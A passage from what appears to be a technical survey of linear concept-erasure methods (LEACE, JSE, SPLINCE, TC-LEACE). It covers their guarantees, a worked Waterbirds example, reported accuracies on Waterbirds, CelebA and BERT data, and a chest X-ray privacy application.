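Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, remove an attribute from a fixed representation with a single formula. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem about when a representation $z$ is useless to a linear classifier that predicts an attribute $c$. No linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when

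$$\mathrm{Cov}(z, c) = 0 .$$

For a binary background, this means that images with water and images with land have the same average representation.

One direction of the proof replaces each image's representation with the average representation of images with the same background. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, this replacement cannot raise the average loss. If the two averages are equal, every image then gets the same score, so the original classifier was no better than a constant guess.

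For the other direction, let $c$ take the values 0 and 1, with mean $p$. For a logistic classifier that always outputs $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is $\mathbb{E}[(p-c)z] = -\mathrm{Cov}(z,c)$. If the covariance is not zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction of $\mathrm{Cov}(z,c)$ lowers the loss, so some linear classifier has a lower loss than the constant prediction.

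The same condition makes HSIC between the representation and the attribute zero when both kernels are linear, because

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c) = \lVert \mathrm{Cov}(z, c)\rVert^2 .$$

LEACE therefore brings to exactly zero a quantity that a penalty would only push down, so merely shrinking a leak is not enough.

The autoencoder's penalty instead compares two blocks, $z_y$ and $z_c$. If the background label is a linear function of $z_c$ and the linear HSIC between the blocks is exactly zero, then $z_y$ has zero covariance with the label and the theorem applies. In practice, training satisfies neither condition exactly.

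Many projections satisfy the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the representation least in mean squared distance. For a binary attribute and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the representation, it can be written as

$$r(z) = z - \sigma\,\frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu)}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(z, c),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean representation. The numerator is the best linear prediction of the background, measured from its mean. LEACE subtracts a multiple of $\sigma$ in proportion to this prediction, so it removes only one of the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 representation.

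The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose each image is represented by a single number, which is 3 for a quarter of water images and −1 for the rest, and −3 for a quarter of land images and 1 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so a logistic classifier fitted to the number learns nothing. But a rule that answers "water" when the number is negative and "land" when it is positive is right 75% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers may recover even more, and the averages may differ again on new images.

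### How erasing the background removes the bird

Let the bird $y$ and the background $c$ each be 1 or −1, equally often, and let them agree on 90% of the training images, so that their correlation is 0.8. The representation is

$$z = (y + n,\; c),$$

where $n$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first number alone identifies 97.7% of the birds in every group.

Deleting the second number would seem to remove the background. But $y + n$ still has a covariance of 0.8 with $c$, because the bird itself predicts the background in these data. The guarantee forbids this too. Here $\sigma = (0.8, 1)$, and LEACE produces

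$$r(z) = (y + n - 0.8c,\; 0) .$$

The average of the remaining number is only 0.2 from zero for the common combinations, such as waterbirds on water, but 1.8 from zero for the rare ones. With a threshold at zero, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 66% in the common groups and rises to almost 100% in the rare groups. The zero-covariance requirement causes this, not LEACE's way of meeting it.

In balanced data the correlation is zero, so the same formula leaves $y + n$ unchanged. Fitting the projection to balanced data would avoid the loss in this example, but it would rely on the same few rare images as the other methods.

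### Joint subspace estimation

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) presents JSE, a method meant to remove background features from a representation while keeping the bird features that help predict the background. JSE fits two logistic classifiers to the representation at once, one for the bird and one for the background, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular.

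A single pair of vectors may not capture everything, so JSE repeats the step. It projects out the bird vector and fits a new pair to what remains, until it finds no more bird directions. It then accepts the current background vector, removes it from the original representation, and starts again to find the next one. Each background direction must pass two statistical tests, which check that it predicts the background better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts the bird. In the example above, the directions of $y + n$ and $c$ are already perpendicular, so JSE can delete the second number and keep the first.

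Holstege, Wouters and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, reduced its representation to 300 principal components, and applied each method before refitting a linear classifier. With bird and background agreeing on 90% of the training images, the accuracies on uncorrelated test data were:

| Method | Two common groups | Two rare groups | Worst group |
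|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% | 72.4% |
| LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% | 61.1% |
| JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% | 87.8% |

The last column shows the worst group's accuracy in each run, averaged over five runs, so it can be lower than every group's own average. LEACE lost accuracy in the common groups and gained it in the rare ones, as in the example, and its worst-group accuracy was lower than with no erasure. JSE kept all four groups close together. When the training data were balanced, all three methods scored between 87.3% and 87.6%, so JSE recovered the accuracy lost to the correlation.

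Which method does better depends on the data. On CelebA photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute was sex, JSE's worst-group accuracy fell to 74.4% at 90% agreement, compared with 59.6% for LEACE and 55.3% for ordinary training. On pairs of sentences represented by BERT, LEACE reached 67.6% and JSE 63.4%. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues suspect that training BERT on the correlated data made the two attributes overlap.

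JSE lacks LEACE's guarantee, since the directions it keeps can still correlate with the background. It also assumes that bird and background occupy perpendicular directions, or at least that perpendicular parts of them carry enough information. The autoencoder doesn't assume this and relies instead on statistical independence on balanced data. JSE's worst-group accuracy was competitive with that of several methods that reweight the training images. This result therefore doesn't show that someone with group labels gains accuracy by erasing the background instead of balancing the data.

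### SPLINCE and the choice of projection

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep the guarantee and add a second requirement. Their projection $P$, called SPLINCE, satisfies

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, c) = 0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(z, y),$$

and changes the representation as little as possible subject to both. It removes the covariance with the background and leaves the covariance with the label exactly as it was. This is possible as long as the two covariances do not point in the same direction.

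In the example, LEACE lowers the squared length of the covariance with the label from 1.64 to 0.13, or 8% of its original size. SPLINCE preserves all of it. Its output is

$$P z = \frac{y + n - 0.8c}{0.36}\,(1,\; 0.8) .$$

This is a constant multiple of the number that LEACE leaves, and it lies along a different direction. A linear classifier without a penalty can undo the constant, so it makes the same predictions after either method, including the same errors in the common groups.

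Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove this in general. Two projections $A$ and $B$ that send the same directions to zero lose the same information. The difference $z - Bz$ lies in the discarded directions, so $A$ sends it to zero too, which gives

$$A z = A B z .$$

The output of $A$ can therefore be computed from the output of $B$, and vice versa, so a linear classifier can produce the same sets of scores after either projection. If the classifier has no penalty on its weights and its loss has a unique minimum, retraining after either projection gives the same predictions.

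The choice matters when one of these conditions fails. A penalty on the classifier makes small features harder to use, so enlarging the label's direction can help. If nobody retrains the last layer, as is usual with large language models, the old weights are applied to different vectors after each projection. The theorem also does not cover an unpenalised classifier when a flat boundary separates the training images perfectly, because the loss then has no minimum.

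Their experiments cover the cases where the choice of projection can make a difference. In one, they trained BERT to recognise biographies of professors, removed gender, and refitted the last layer with a penalty on squared weights. They varied how strongly profession and gender were correlated in training and tested on data without the correlation. SPLINCE outperformed the other projections when the training data were highly imbalanced. All the projections had discarded the same directions, so this is evidence that SPLINCE helps a penalised last layer make better use of the remaining information.

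### What remains within each class

Preserving the label's covariance also has a drawback. After erasure in the example, the number $y + n - 0.8c$ averages 0.2 for waterbirds on water and 1.8 for waterbirds on land. The background is therefore easy to predict among waterbirds alone, and is hidden only when the two classes are pooled.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for binary labels. The covariance between an erased representation $r$ and the background is the sum of two parts:

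$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r, c \mid y)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid y],\, \mathbb{E}[c \mid y]\big) .$$

Suppose the left side is zero, as LEACE and SPLINCE require, and the background is also linearly unpredictable within each class, which makes the first term on the right zero. The second term must then be zero too. If bird and background are correlated, this is possible only when both classes have the same average representation, and by LEACE's theorem a linear classifier then cannot use the representation to predict the class. So when bird and background are correlated, any projection that makes the background linearly unpredictable overall but keeps the class linearly predictable must leave the background linearly predictable within at least one class.

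He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, which removes the differences between backgrounds within each class but leaves the overall correlation in place. In the example, it deletes $c$ and leaves $y + n$, which predicts the background only to the extent that the bird does. TC-LEACE is a linear counterpart of the conditional penalty of Funke and colleagues.

Their application is privacy. Hospitals may share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but the same vectors may reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis, even though a classifier predicted it less well overall from the erased representation than the diagnosis alone would have allowed. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Leakage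 within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so the tube was not shown to be completely hidden. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, the gain was concentrated in pairs whose two attributes were strongly associated.

### What the autoencoder keeps

The best argument for the autoencoder is that it separates information instead of discarding it. DFR returns classifier weights, and LEACE returns an edited representation. Subtracting that representation from the original recovers only one number per image, the linear prediction of the background. The autoencoder's background block can hold many numbers, so a researcher could examine whether it distinguishes a lake from an ocean, or combine one image's background block with another's label block and decode the result. The researcher could also inspect the residual.

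JSE weakens this argument because it also produces a set of bird directions, a set of background directions and a remainder. The autoencoder's advantage over JSE is that its blocks need not be perpendicular. It is unknown whether this gives cleaner blocks, because Darbinyan and colleagues measured how well their representations classify birds but did not test what the background block and the residual contain.
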